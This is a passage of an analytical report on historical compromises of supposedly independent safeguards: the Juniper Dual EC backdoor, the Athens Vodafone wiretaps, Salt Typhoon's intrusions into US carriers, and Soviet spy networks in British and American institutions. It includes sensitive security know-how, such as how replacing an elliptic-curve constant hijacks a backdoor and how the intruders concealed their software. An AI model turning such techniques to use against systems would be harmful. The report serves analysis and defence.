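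Juniper told a researcher in 2016 that it had added Dual EC because of a "customer requirement", according to a message seen by Reuters. It has never named the customer. A former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees told Bloomberg that the customer was the Department of Defense, the NSA's parent department, and that it had made Dual EC a condition of some future contracts. Some Juniper engineers were concerned because they knew of the suspected backdoor. Bloomberg's four sources were anonymous, and some had only been briefed about the relevant meetings.

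This account does not explain why Juniper used its own Q. If Juniper wanted to give the NSA access, the standard's Q would have been enough. A new Q would have kept the agency out unless it also knew the new *d*. If Juniper wanted to keep everyone out, it could have followed the standard's procedure for choosing points verifiably at random, as described in Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, and published the result. Juniper has provided no evidence that it generated Q safely. The members of Congress asked the NSA whether it had requested values different from the published ones. Such a request would explain the choice, but no public answer has settled the question.

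Checkoway and colleagues found that the intruder's very small change replaced Q's *x*-coordinate and the expected answer in the generator's self-test. Somebody also added a hidden administrator password. Bloomberg dates this second backdoor to 2014, which is probably wrong because Checkoway and colleagues found it in an April 2013 release.

### What Juniper told Congress

In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden in July 2020, Juniper Networks (2020) blamed a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" that had gained the ability to read and change the ScreenOS source code. The company said it had hired outside investigators and reported the attack to the FBI. It also emphasised its reliance on NIST's standards, although it had used its own Q against the standard's advice.

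The letter claimed that Dual EC had "neither caused nor aided" the intrusion. Matthew Green, one of the researchers who analysed ScreenOS, told CyberScoop in *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help* that this was technically true, because the hackers had not used Dual EC to break into Juniper. But they apparently used it afterwards to spy on Juniper's customers. According to the lawmakers' 2021 letter, quoted in FCW's *Lawmakers press NSA for answers about Juniper hack from 2015* (2021), Juniper confirmed that the 2012 change could be exploited to decrypt customers' data.

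Juniper admitted to Congress that it had never investigated why it adopted Dual EC, Reuters reported. It also said that nobody involved in that decision still worked there, according to SecurityWeek. In 2018, NSA officials told Wyden's staff about a "lessons learned" report, which the agency later said it could not find.

### The case against APT 5

Two people familiar with the case told Reuters that investigators had blamed the Chinese government, but would not describe the evidence. Bloomberg named APT 5, a hacking group linked to that government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document that its reporters reviewed. According to this account, the hackers stole ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer in 2012 and soon returned to alter the code on a server where Juniper prepared new releases.

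MITRE ATT&CK's *APT5* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking groups, describes a China-based espionage group with a strong interest in network devices and their software. That fits the attack, but other intelligence services have the same interest. According to Bloomberg, a leaked 2011 document showed that British intelligence had developed secret ways into at least 13 models of NetScreen firewall.

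The press reports may all rely on the same investigation, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. China has denied involvement and objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence. When CyberScoop reported on the case in 2021, the US government had not publicly said who was responsible or what data they had obtained.

There is also no proof that anyone decrypted a customer's traffic. The intruder had little reason to install a new Q without knowing its *d*, but no victims other than Juniper had come forward by the time of Bloomberg's investigation. The day after Juniper's announcement, Reuters (2015) reported that the company had received no reports of anyone exploiting the flaws. The lack of reports is weak reassurance, because decrypting recorded traffic leaves no trace on the firewall for a customer to find.

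### Four checks that relied on one another

NIST, a certification laboratory, Juniper and its customers could each have prevented or detected part of the problem.

Kelsey acknowledged in his presentation that NIST lacked expertise in elliptic curves and relied on the NSA for it. People involved in drafting the standard had noticed the possible backdoor, and also that Dual EC withheld too few bits, which made its output not quite random. The drafters' changes solved neither problem. Threatpost reported that in 2014 a panel of outside experts concluded that NIST had depended too much on the NSA's cryptographers and should have paid more attention to outside criticism.

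The laboratory evaluated ScreenOS under FIPS, the US government's standards for cryptographic products. Those standards did not allow certification of Dual EC with a different Q, but ScreenOS was certified with X9.31 as its generator. The laboratory failed to notice that X9.31 never ran.

According to Bloomberg's sources, Juniper's engineers knew about the suspected backdoor, but the company used the algorithm because NIST had approved it. Juniper also trusted a second generator that it evidently had not checked. The company found an intrusion in 2012 but mistook it for an attempt to steal trade secrets and missed the change to ScreenOS.

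Customers had the certificate and Juniper's assurances, and few could have reverse-engineered the software themselves. These customers included much of the US government. In January 2016 a House committee asked some two dozen agencies whether they used devices running ScreenOS (Menn, 2016, *Congress to probe Juniper 'back door' exposure, possible U.S. involvement*). If Bloomberg is right, the Department of Defense was relying on a product whose weakness it had requested, through a standard that one of its own agencies had helped to write.

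Four approvals are little better than one if the later reviewers accept the first reviewer's judgment, just as Multichain's extra nodes added little while one account controlled them all. At Juniper the checks did not overlap completely, since the laboratory was responsible for the software as well as the algorithm. But nobody both questioned Q and traced the random numbers through the device to their source.

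Numbers produced with the intruder's Q look as random as numbers produced with any other Q, so more testing of the output would not have revealed the problem. A reviewer would have had to ask how Juniper chose Q, and then check that each new release contained the same value.

### How one constant changed the owner of a backdoor

The NSA uses the term NOBUS, or "nobody but us", for a weakness that only it can use. The idea is reasonable up to a point, because Dual EC is secure, as far as anyone has publicly shown, against people who do not know *d*. An agency that keeps *d* secret can therefore leave a product safe from everyone else.

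The intruder at Juniper did not need to steal *d*, because someone who can replace Q can choose their own secret. In the example modulo 101, P was 35, Q was 5 and the secret was 7. An intruder can choose a different secret, say 11, and calculate the matching Q, which is 95 because 11 × 95 = 1,045, or 35 modulo 101. If the intruder replaces the 5 with 95, a generator in state 45 outputs 45 × 95 = 4,275, or 33. The intruder calculates 11 × 33 = 363, or 60, which is the correct next state. The holder of the old secret calculates 7 × 33 = 231, or 29, which is wrong, and can no longer read the traffic.

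The self-test would have caught this change if the intruder at Juniper had made no other. It started the generator from a known state and compared the output with a stored answer, which would be 23 in the example. That is why the intruder also replaced the stored answer.

Protecting the old secret more carefully would not have stopped the intruder. Even if its owner had split *d* into shares held by several effectively independent custodians, the intruder could have changed the public constant, making *d* useless for reading the traffic. Checkoway and colleagues see this as a problem for any system that gives police or intelligence agencies special access to encrypted data. Designers have mostly worried about theft of the agencies' key, but an attacker who can alter the software may be able to replace that key with another.

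Dual EC let the intruder add silent eavesdropping to ScreenOS with less risk of being noticed. The intruder did it by changing Q, because Juniper's own engineers had already made the much larger code changes it required back in 2008. In a product without Dual EC, the intruder would normally have had to make those changes too. An intruder who can rewrite source code can add a backdoor whether or not one already exists, as the hidden password shows, and it too remained in ScreenOS until December 2015. But using the password meant logging in to each firewall, which left a small record unless the hacker deleted it.

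The argument also holds whether or not somebody designed Juniper's version as a backdoor. If nobody ever knew the original *d*, the intruder made an accidental weakness usable; otherwise, the intruder took over the access of whoever knew it.

Juniper's first patch put back its old Q, which would have restored access for anyone who knew the old *d*. The company committed to removing Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' findings.

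Three former intelligence officials told Reuters that the NSA must now weigh the possible damage before it seeks a backdoor, and arrange for a warning if an adversary takes the backdoor over. Such a warning could be hard to produce in a case like Juniper's. Only someone who had been decrypting traffic with the old *d* could have told from the traffic alone that Q had changed, because their decryption would have stopped working. There is no public evidence that anyone was doing this.

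## How were phone companies' own wiretap systems turned against their customers?

At Juniper, the intruder exploited a weak random number generator that the company had already built into its firewalls. The people who tapped the phones of Greece's leaders in 2004 and 2005 also relied mostly on an existing feature, the lawful intercept function in telephone exchanges, which copies a customer's calls to the police when a court orders it. They activated it at Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator, without a court order. Twenty years later, US agencies reported that Chinese hackers had broken into several competing carriers and copied information about court-ordered surveillance.

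### Two programs for one wiretap

Vodafone Greece used exchanges made by the Swedish company Ericsson. Prevelakis and Spinellis explain in *The Athens Affair* that a lawful wiretap on these exchanges normally involves two programs. Phone company staff enter the court's order in the interception management system (IMS), which keeps a record of it. The remote-control equipment subsystem (RES) runs inside the exchange. When the target makes or receives a call, RES copies the conversation to a phone line that the police use.

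Each program has its own list of targets. Suppose staff have entered court orders for customers A and B, but RES is tapping A, B and C. An auditor who compares the two lists will see that nobody ordered the tap on C.

Vodafone had not bought IMS, which Ericsson sold as an optional extra, but it received RES in early 2003 as part of a general software upgrade. According to The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015), Vodafone had no use for either program because Greek law did not yet provide for such wiretaps. The upgrade enabled Vodafone's exchanges to copy calls, but the company had no system for ordering or recording the copying.

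Ericsson mentioned RES to Vodafone in a letter that came with the upgrade, but a company has little reason to watch a function it never uses. In *Debugging the Greek cellphone scandal*, Blaze (2007) noted that wiretapping interfaces seemed to get little technical scrutiny, although security researchers had warned for years that such interfaces would attract abuse.

### Software that kept its own list

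An exchange may have to run for decades without a break, so Ericsson designed its software to accept changes while calls continue. The intruders used this feature to alter 29 of the roughly 1,760 blocks of code in Vodafone's exchanges. Their software sent commands directly to RES. Investigators later reconstructed the software, which was about 6,500 lines long.

The intruders installed the software on three exchanges between 4 and 10 August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics. They added it to a fourth in October but did not use that one for monitoring. When a target was on the phone, the exchange sent a copy of the call to one of 14 prepaid mobile phones, where the intruders could listen to it or record it. It also sent text messages with the target's location. Mobile phones encrypt calls only as far as the nearest base station, and the calls then cross the company's core network unencrypted,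 so the intruders did not have to decrypt the copies.

The software kept itself out of the exchange's list of active programs. Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that it also falsified the checksums, short codes that technicians use to see whether a program has changed. The intruders could use a hidden command to switch off the exchange's log before updating their list of targets. Like Bybit's signers, Vodafone's technicians were checking a system through displays that the intruders controlled.

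The Register's *Greek mobile wiretap scandal unpicked* suggests that IMS might have helped Vodafone detect the taps. This is doubtful because the intruders stored their targets' numbers in a hidden part of the exchange's memory rather than in its official register. In the example above, C would have been on neither list, so the auditor would have found no discrepancy.

A better check would have used call records on a separate computer. Every time a target made a call, the exchange also connected to one of the prepaid phones, so the two sets of calls would have matched closely in time. Prevelakis and Spinellis point out that phone companies already analyse such records, but for marketing.

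The intruders tapped about 100 phones, which belonged to the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and his wife; the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice; the mayor of Athens; senior military officers; journalists; peace activists; and a Greek-American employee of the US embassy. Investigators recovered records of who had called whom, when and for how long. Nobody has found any recordings, so it is unclear how many conversations the intruders heard.

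### How Vodafone and the police lost the evidence

Ericsson found the software after text messages failed in January 2005 and told Vodafone on 4 March. Giorgos Koronias, Vodafone Greece's chief executive, ordered its removal on 8 March, two days before he informed the government. If the taps had kept running, the police might have located the prepaid phones. Koronias later said the company had to react immediately.

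Prevelakis and Spinellis think the removal almost certainly warned the intruders. However, their timeline shows that the prepaid phones made no more calls after 4 March, the day Ericsson informed Vodafone, so somebody with inside knowledge may have warned the intruders before the removal. This is weak evidence, because the phones were meant mainly to receive calls and had seldom made any.

Routine deletion and upgrades destroyed other evidence. The exchanges kept their logs for only five days to leave space for billing data. In July 2005 Vodafone upgraded two of the three servers that gave access to the exchanges' management system, which wiped their access logs, and it had no backups. It also destroyed the visitors' book at one site after the usual six months. The book could have been important because, according to a state report, the last person to access the exchange before the text messages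 failed had a visitor's badge. The police could have impounded the equipment but mostly interviewed employees and accepted what Vodafone gave them.

Sources disagree on whether anyone at Vodafone helped the intruders. Neos Kosmos reports that ADAE, the Greek authority for communications privacy, concluded in 2006 that company insiders had been "absolutely necessary" at certain stages. Prevelakis and Spinellis found no conclusive evidence of this and thought the intruders could have worked remotely. Suspicion also fell on Intracom, a Greek company that had written much of the software for Ericsson's exchanges, because one of the four exchanges stood on its premises. Many of Intracom's current and former programmers had the rare skills required, but this is far from proof that any of them took part.

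ADAE fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006 for failing to protect its network, according to The Independent's *Vodafone fined £50m for wiretaps*. EDRi, a European digital rights group, reported that Vodafone called the fine illegal and groundless and wanted to establish Ericsson's responsibility. The telecoms regulator fined the company another €19.1 million in October 2007, as Belic (2007) reported in *Vodafone Hellas fined over tapping*. ADAE later reduced its own fine to €50 million, according to Papageorgiou's (2019) *The Greek wiretapping scandal and the false promise of intelligence cooperation*.

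It was reasonable to hold Vodafone responsible, because it had destroyed evidence and left a powerful function unguarded. But Prevelakis and Spinellis argue that punishing the operator when nobody can find the culprits gives other companies a reason to keep quiet about similar intrusions.

### The death of Costas Tsalikidis

On 9 March 2005, the day after Koronias ordered the removal, Costas Tsalikidis's mother found him hanged in his Athens apartment. He was 38 and in charge of network planning at Vodafone Greece. He had been responsible for accepting Ericsson's software, so he could have helped the intruders or discovered them, but nobody has established that he did either.

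The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece* (2017) sets out most of the conflicting findings about his death.

| Date | Source | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| April 2005 | First coroner | Death by hanging |
| June 2006 | Athens prosecutor | No sign of a crime, but a causal link between the death and the wiretapping |
| November 2010 | Expert engaged by the family | Most likely sedated or poisoned, then hanged after death |
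| 2012–2013 | Laboratories and coroners, after an exhumation | No poison or drugs found, but a broken bone in the neck; two of three coroners called the cause unclear |
| June 2014 | Athens prosecutor | No reason to change the 2006 decision |
| November 2017 | European Court of Human Rights | Evidence inconclusive and investigation inadequate |

The broken hyoid bone is consistent with strangulation, but the first coroner had described the bone as normal, and the laboratory could not tell whether it had broken before or after death. The negative drug tests are also inconclusive because seven years had passed. A second expert engaged by the family thought the evidence could not establish either suicide or homicide.

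The court ruled that Greece had violated Tsalikidis's right to life by failing to investigate his death properly, partly because the prosecutor closed the case in 2014 without explaining the contradictions. It did not find that anyone had killed him. iNFOnews' *Greek phone executive’s death in wiretap case ruled murder* reports that a Greek prosecutor then brought murder charges against unknown perpetrators. Despite the headline, this was an accusation, not a ruling.

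### What the warrant against a US official establishes

In February 2015 a Greek investigator issued an arrest warrant for an American who had worked at the US embassy in Athens. Greek Reporter's *Warrant Issued for Former US Embassy Employee on Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (2015) says he was accused of espionage and of buying four phones in Piraeus in June 2004, three of which the intruders used for the taps. The Intercept identified him as William Basil, a CIA officer who worked under diplomatic cover.

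The evidence against the embassy is stronger than the evidence against Basil. According to The Intercept, somebody moved a SIM card from one of the prepaid phones to a phone registered to the embassy, and investigators traced more than 40 calls between that phone and embassy numbers. This strongly suggests that somebody connected with the embassy had handled equipment from the operation. The case against Basil depended partly on the manager of the Piraeus shop, who, when shown photographs, said that Basil's wife was "known" there. The prosecutor believed that she had acted for him. Neither piece of evidence shows who wrote or installed the software.

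The Intercept also quotes an unnamed former US intelligence official as saying that the NSA installed the taps with the Greek government's approval, to watch for terrorists during the Olympics. The NSA supposedly switched them off after the Games and then secretly switched them on again. Two pieces of evidence support parts of this account. NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that the agency hacked Greek communications providers for the Games, though they do not specifically describe the taps on politicians. ADAE also found that the intruders removed some of the software on 28 September 2004 and installed new software within a week.

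The Intercept reports that the NSA began targeting Greek officials after the Games, but The Independent reports that the prime minister and other prominent people were targets from just before the Games. The CIA and NSA declined to comment. If the former official is right, the Greek government had agreed to secret wiretapping that it could not supervise, and it had no way to make sure the wiretapping stopped.

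No court has tested the warrant's accusation at trial. In October 2016 another prosecutor proposed trying Basil on spying charges, according to Statewatch's *GREECE*. iNFOnews later noted that the investigations had not named anyone as responsible for the wiretapping. American involvement is the best-supported explanation, but it remains unproven.

### Salt Typhoon and the competing carriers

The intruders in Athens tapped calls at a single company, whose four exchanges shared an owner and equipment, much like DigiNotar's eight certificate servers. The intrusions that US agencies began to describe in 2024 are better evidence about separate companies because the victims included direct competitors.

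Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese state. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the group had broken into AT&T, Verizon and Lumen, three large American carriers. On 13 November the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed that hackers affiliated with China had compromised several telecommunications companies. The hackers had stolen call records and intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

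The agencies did not say that the hackers had ordered their own wiretaps, as the intruders in Athens did. But a foreign intelligence service could learn from the existing orders which of its agents the FBI was watching. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires US carriers to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps, so a customer who changes carriers moves to another company with the same kind of capability.

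In December 2024, White House official Anne Neuberger said nine American carriers had been affected. In August 2025, the FBI said at least 200 American companies and 80 countries had been affected, but those figures include victims other than phone companies.

Agencies from the United States and 12 other countries also published a joint advisory that month linking the hackers to three Chinese technology companies that supply China's intelligence services. The agencies were cautious about treating the hackers as one group, writing that the activity only partly overlapped with what security companies call Salt Typhoon. China denies involvement.

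Several carriers have disputed or limited the account of what happened to them:

- AT&T and Verizon acknowledged in December 2024 that the hackers had targeted a small number of their customers, but said their networks were now clear or the incident contained.
- Lumen said it had no evidence that the hackers had accessed customer data on its network.
- T-Mobile said it had stopped an attack before the hackers reached customers' calls or messages, and could not tell whether Salt Typhoon was responsible.

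Outsiders cannot easily check these statements. In February 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell said AT&T and Verizon were blocking the release of security assessments she had requested.

### Why competition did not keep the carriers separate

Academic papers rely on commercial rivals like AT&T and Verizon not to collude. Nobody has suggested that the two companies cooperated with the hackers or with each other, but their rivalry did not protect them, because the hackers needed no one's cooperation.

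The carriers were separate companies, but they also bought equipment from the same suppliers and connected their networks to each other. According to the joint advisory, the hackers mostly used publicly known flaws in routers, the devices that direct traffic between networks. Carriers buy routers from the same few manufacturers, so an attacker can try the same method on many carriers. The hackers also used trusted connections between networks to move from one organisation to another. Phone companies have to connect their networks so that their customers can call each other, and T-Mobile said that the attack it stopped had come from a connected provider's network.

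Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into each of two carriers. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of both is 1%. If breaking into the first carrier gives the attacker a method or connection that raises the chance at the second to 50%, the chance of both is 5%. The second carrier still reduces the risk, but much less than one would expect from its separate ownership.

Hackers can break into a company's network without reaching its most sensitive systems, as Lumen's and T-Mobile's statements illustrate. The count of nine breached carriers therefore does not mean that the hackers could have stolen a well-protected secret from each.

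In December 2024 CISA advised people at high risk, such as senior officials, to use messaging services with end-to-end encryption, so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt what is sent. The encryption protects the content of a call or message even if every carrier that handles it is compromised. It does not hide all records of who contacted whom, and it prevents the carrier from giving police a readable copy under a court order.

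## How did single spy networks reach several separate institutions at once?

The hackers who broke into several American phone companies needed no help from insiders. A spy service can also reach several institutions through their employees. If a clerk at each of two custodians sells a share to the same foreign service, the service can combine the shares, even if neither clerk knows about the other.

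Soviet intelligence had well-placed agents in three famous cases. The Cambridge Five were friends and acquaintances who drew one another into spying and took jobs across the British government. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall both gave away secrets of the American atomic bomb, but historians generally hold that neither knew the other was a spy. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI separately offered their services to the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, in 1985.

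### Five friends in the British government

According to Reuters' *Secret UK files detailing confessions of Cambridge Five spies released* (2025), the Cambridge Five were former Cambridge students who passed information to the Soviets from the 1930s until at least the 1950s. A Soviet officer in London recruited Kim Philby in 1934. Philby suggested Donald Maclean and Guy Burgess, Burgess introduced Anthony Blunt, and Blunt pointed out John Cairncross. They then found jobs in institutions that kept secrets from one another.

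| Institution | Members of the group who worked there |
|---|---|
| Foreign Office | Maclean, 1935–51; Cairncross, 1936–38; Burgess, 1944–51 |
| MI6 (foreign intelligence) | Burgess, 1939–40; Philby, 1940–51; Cairncross, 1943–45 |
| MI5 (domestic security) | Blunt, 1940–45 |
| Government Code and Cypher School (codebreaking) | Cairncross, 1942–43 |
| Treasury and Cabinet Office | Cairncross, 1938–42 and, at the Treasury, 1945–51 |

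Markson (2025) reports in *The civil servant who spied for the Soviet Union for 15 years* that Cairncross confessed in 1964 to having spied from 1936 to 1951. He worked in five institutions during that time. If a secret key is divided between two custodians, an employee can copy one share, then take a job with the other custodian and obtain the second. Refreshing the shares between the two jobs would make the first copy useless.

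With Blunt in MI5 and Philby in MI6, Moscow could compare what the two services knew, but it did not always trust the result. Historians who have used KGB records report that both men said Britain was running no important agents against the Soviet Union. Moscow found this so hard to believe that in 1943 it suspected the British of controlling the whole group and sent a team to London to follow its own agents. The suspicion was wrong, but it was reasonable because the agents were friends who had recruited one another and could all have been part of one deception. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence than agreement between strangers.

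The friends could also protect each other. In 1945 a KGB officer, Konstantin Volkov, tried to defect to the West and offered details of Soviet moles. ABC News' *Queen Elizabeth II wasn't told about Soviet spy in her palace* reports that Philby later admitted betraying him. An agent in a service that hunted spies could protect agents in every other institution. But the friendships could also expose them. Burgess had lodged with Philby in Washington, so Philby came under suspicion when Burgess and Maclean fled to the Soviet Union in 1951. He lost his post, though MI6 later used him again as an agent in Beirut.

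Much of the new evidence comes from more than 100 MI5 files released in January 2025. The National Archives' *Confessions from the Cambridge Five* lists interrogation transcripts, bugged telephone calls and surveillance reports among them. The confessions need to be read with caution. Philby confessed in January 1963 to Nicholas Elliott, a friend and fellow officer, and fled to Moscow soon afterwards, so he may have admitted only what he thought MI6 already knew.

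### Overlapping reports from Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, designed its weapons at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Fuchs, a German refugee in the British team, worked there on the theory of implosion, in which specially shaped explosives called lenses surround a ball of plutonium and direct their blast evenly inward, squeezing the plutonium until a chain reaction begins. Hall, who was 18 when he arrived, took part in implosion experiments. David Greenglass, an army machinist, helped make moulds for the lenses and supplied sketches of them.

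The three men's material overlapped, which helped Soviet scientists judge whether the Americans were feeding them false designs. Suppose they thought any one report had a 20% chance of being a plant. If Fuchs and Hall were independent, the chance that both reports were plants would be 4%. If one American officer controlled both men, it would still be 20%. The adversary therefore also had reason to value effective independence among its own sources. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American implosion design.

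Some of the agents were linked by a shared courier. In June 1945 Harry Gold collected material from Fuchs in Santa Fe and then from Greenglass in Albuquerque. After Fuchs confessed in 1950, investigators identified Gold, and Gold led them to Greenglass. Hall used other couriers, so this chain did not lead investigators to him. He came under suspicion through decrypted Soviet messages, but prosecutors never charged him.

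Los Alamos was a single laboratory, so its case is weaker evidence about separate institutions than the Cambridge Five. The Los Alamos case is better evidence that agents can supply matching parts of a secret without coordinating.

### One service inside the CIA and the FBI

Ames was responsible for checking the CIA's Soviet operations for signs of betrayal. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994) reports that he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in April 1985 with a note asking for $50,000. On 13 June he handed over documents identifying more than ten important CIA and FBI sources. He had carried five to seven pounds of paper out of CIA headquarters in plastic bags.

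Hanssen, an FBI supervisor who had already spied for Soviet military intelligence from 1979 to 1981, wrote to the KGB that October. He named the FBI's two most important Soviet sources, the KGB officers Valeriy Martynov and Sergey Motorin. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), this confirmed what Ames had told the KGB in June. The Soviets executed both men.

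Hanssen never told his handlers his name, so the KGB could not have introduced him to Ames even if it had wanted to. It could still compare their information. (Hanssen did try the Cambridge method once, when he suggested that the KGB recruit his closest friend, an American military attaché.)

Both agencies knew the names of Martynov and Motorin, so either spy could betray the two men on his own, just as any one certificate authority could forge a certificate. The agencies shared other secrets too, so a spy in either one could steal them. In the early 1980s Hanssen worked in an FBI budget unit that arranged joint funding with the CIA and the National Security Agency, which gave him sensitive information from outside his own agency.

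If the CIA and FBI had each held one share of a key, Ames could not have obtained the whole key alone in June. By October the KGB had a source in each agency and might have obtained both shares, if Ames and Hanssen had access to them.

Official reviews link Ames to at least ten executions and Hanssen to at least three, but both counts include Martynov and Motorin, so adding the figures would count their deaths twice.

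### How the overlap misled investigators

A third American, Edward Lee Howard, was betraying some of the same operations to the KGB in 1985. The CIA had dismissed him in 1983. A Soviet defector's information exposed him in the summer of 1985, and his betrayal seemed to explain the CIA's first losses. By mid-1988 the CIA had concluded that it had lost 16 recruited sources. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, Howard had certainly known about three and might have known about seven more, but could not have known about the other six.

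Investigators usually look for a spy by listing everyone who knew about each lost operation and checking which names recur. This can fail when there are several spies. Suppose an agency loses operations A, B, C and D. One spy knew about A, B and C, another knew about C and D, and an honest supervisor knew about all four. An investigator looking for one person who could have betrayed all four would suspect the supervisor and clear both spies.

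The KGB added to the confusion by telling its own staff that Howard was mainly to blame. In June 1988 it had an officer tell the CIA that five of the lost cases had failed because of poor spycraft. The CIA spent much of the next two years analysing this claim.

Each American agency had trouble looking for a spy in its own ranks. In 1986 six FBI agents began investigating the loss of Martynov and Motorin. They found that as many as 250 people in the FBI's Washington field office alone had probably known about the two men, but investigated none of them. They reported in September 1987 that they had found no evidence of a current spy in the FBI, but did not mention that they had barely looked for one. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997) adds that the team looked mainly for explanations outside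 the FBI, especially at the CIA.

The inspector general's office changed its interpretation of one piece of evidence between its two reviews. In 1988 an FBI study of more than 50 failed operations suggested that a spy in the CIA was the more likely cause. The 1997 review used the study to argue that the FBI should have worked with the CIA sooner. That advice was sound, because a joint search would probably have found Ames earlier. But in 2003 the office reported that Hanssen had betrayed most of the important operations in the study. When the 1997 review attributed the losses of 1985 and 1986 to Ames, Hanssen was still working for the FBI.

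After arresting Ames in 1994, the FBI knew another spy remained and again concluded that he worked at the CIA. It spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer and did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees until late 2000. Hanssen found the investigation on the FBI's computer system in 1999, learned the suspect's name within a day and decided to warn the KGB. The FBI later cleared the officer.

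### Trust inherited from earlier employers

Until the early 1950s, British vetting consisted mainly of checking a person's name against MI5's records, which could not catch former students who had learned to hide their communism. The spies' social background and personal connections also helped them. A senior MI6 officer vouched for Philby because he knew Philby's family. Still, The Cipher Brief's *A Cold War Spy Dossier Revealed* argues that the newly released files show British services sometimes came close to identifying the spies.

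MI5 had received reports that Fuchs was a communist but allowed him to do secret work, and the Americans accepted Britain's assurance that he was safe without really examining him themselves. The checks on Juniper's random number generator had a similar weakness, since later reviewers relied on earlier approvals.

The same thing happened within the CIA. Ames's supervisors in Mexico City knew that he drank heavily, and one recommended counselling. His next supervisors, in the division that ran Soviet operations, did not learn about the drinking. A former supervisor who remembered his good work in New York had asked for him to be assigned there. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that a CIA officer who had completed training and an overseas posting was often treated as "a member of the club".

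Formal checks did not help when staff kept the results apart. In April 1991 a background investigation found that Ames was living far beyond his salary. The CIA's security office received the report on the day he took a polygraph test, but the examiner did not see it. Ames showed signs of deception about contacts with foreigners but passed a second test four days later. Investigators then became less suspicious of him, although they still could not fully explain his money.

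Hanssen looked much less like the popular idea of a spy. He attended mass daily, had six children and expressed strongly anti-communist views. The FBI never gave him a polygraph test or asked him to disclose his finances, and it reinvestigated his background only once in 25 years. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, reported unexplained cash in Hanssen's home to a supervisor, who dismissed the concern.

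Reluctance to suspect colleagues is partly reasonable. In the 1960s and early 1970s, CIA officials searching for a Soviet mole damaged the careers of several innocent officers. The FBI later did similar harm when it wrongly suspected the CIA officer. The bureau evidently found it easier to suspect someone at another agency than one of its own employees.

### What the compartments still protected

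These spies could pass on only what they could learn. Greenglass understood far less about the bomb than Fuchs or Hall, and his sketches were crude. The two physicists learned more, partly because J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had insisted that its scientists be free to discuss their work. The project restricted the flow of information between its sites more tightly.

The CIA tightened its compartments in January 1986 by greatly limiting who could learn about new Soviet sources, and those sources then seemed to survive. This suggests that the limits worked but doesn't prove it, because Ames had left his counterintelligence job the previous October for language training and moved to Rome in July. Better evidence comes from 1992, when he was working on drug trafficking and complained to the KGB, "My lack of access frustrates me". Even this may have been partly an excuse,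 since he was asking for money at the time. In late 1993 changes to the CIA's computers gave him access to more secrets, but he was arrested before he could meet the KGB again to deliver them.

The number of people with access also matters. Suppose each person independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy. Among 250 people, the chance of at least one spy is about 22%. Among 40, roughly the number of CIA employees who had access to all the sources lost in 1985 and 1986, it is about 4%. A thief who needed a spy in both groups would have about a 0.9% chance of finding one in each, or about 0.15% if the larger group were cut to 40.

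A less determined adversary would probably find it harder to reach several institutions than these cases suggest. Soviet intelligence prioritized both Britain and the atomic bomb, and it could wait years for a student to reach a useful post. It also approached people who refused or had little to offer, and there is no complete count of its failures.

But effort does not explain everything, because Fuchs, Hall, Howard, Ames and Hanssen all volunteered. A service with money or a cause to offer may gain agents in two institutions without targeting either. The institutions can influence how many people volunteer. After his arrest Hanssen said he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. He may have been shifting some of the blame to the FBI, but the bureau had given him little reason to fear detection.

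## How were these compromises discovered, and after how long?

Robert Hanssen first sold secrets to Soviet intelligence in 1979, and the FBI arrested him more than 21 years later. Bybit's loss of $1.5 billion became public on the day of the theft. The time to discovery depends on which event it is measured from and who has to know, so the table gives separate dates for insiders and for the public. Insiders here are people at the victim company, or at an authority able to investigate, who had no part in the scheme.

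| Case | Start | First warning | Insiders' detection | Public confirmation | Means of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | 4 June 1970 | 1977: former head of research told Swiss police | Autumn 1993: Swiss intelligence (23 years) | 11 February 2020 (49 years 8 months) | Employees' accounts, then leaked histories |
| Omnisec | Disputed, 1987 at the earliest | Not known | Not known | November 2020 | Swiss inquiry into Crypto AG |
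| WoSign and StartCom | 1 November 2015 | February 2016: Mozilla's questions | By September 2016: Mozilla | 9 September 2016 (10 months) | Company registers |
| TrustCor | Not established | Not known | Not known | November 2022 (connections only) | Research on phone apps |
| Multichain | Not established | 24 May 2023: stuck transfers | After 21 May 2023 | 14 July 2023 | Chief executive's detention |
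| Bitfinex | Theft on 2 August 2016 | None known | August 2016 | August 2016 | Missing money |
| Ronin | Theft on 23 March 2022 | None known | 29 March 2022 (6 days) | 29 March 2022 (6 days) | A user's failed withdrawal |
| WazirX | Theft on 18 July 2024 | Mismatched signatures just before, according to Liminal | July 2024 | July 2024 | Missing money |
| Bybit | Theft on 21 February 2025 | None known | Same day | Same day | Missing money |
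| DigiNotar | 17 June 2011 | None known | 19 July 2011 (32 days) | 28 August 2011 (72 days) | Routine check, then a browser warning |
| Juniper | By August 2012 | 2007: experts' warning about Dual EC | Late 2015 | 17 December 2015 (over 3 years) | Internal code review |
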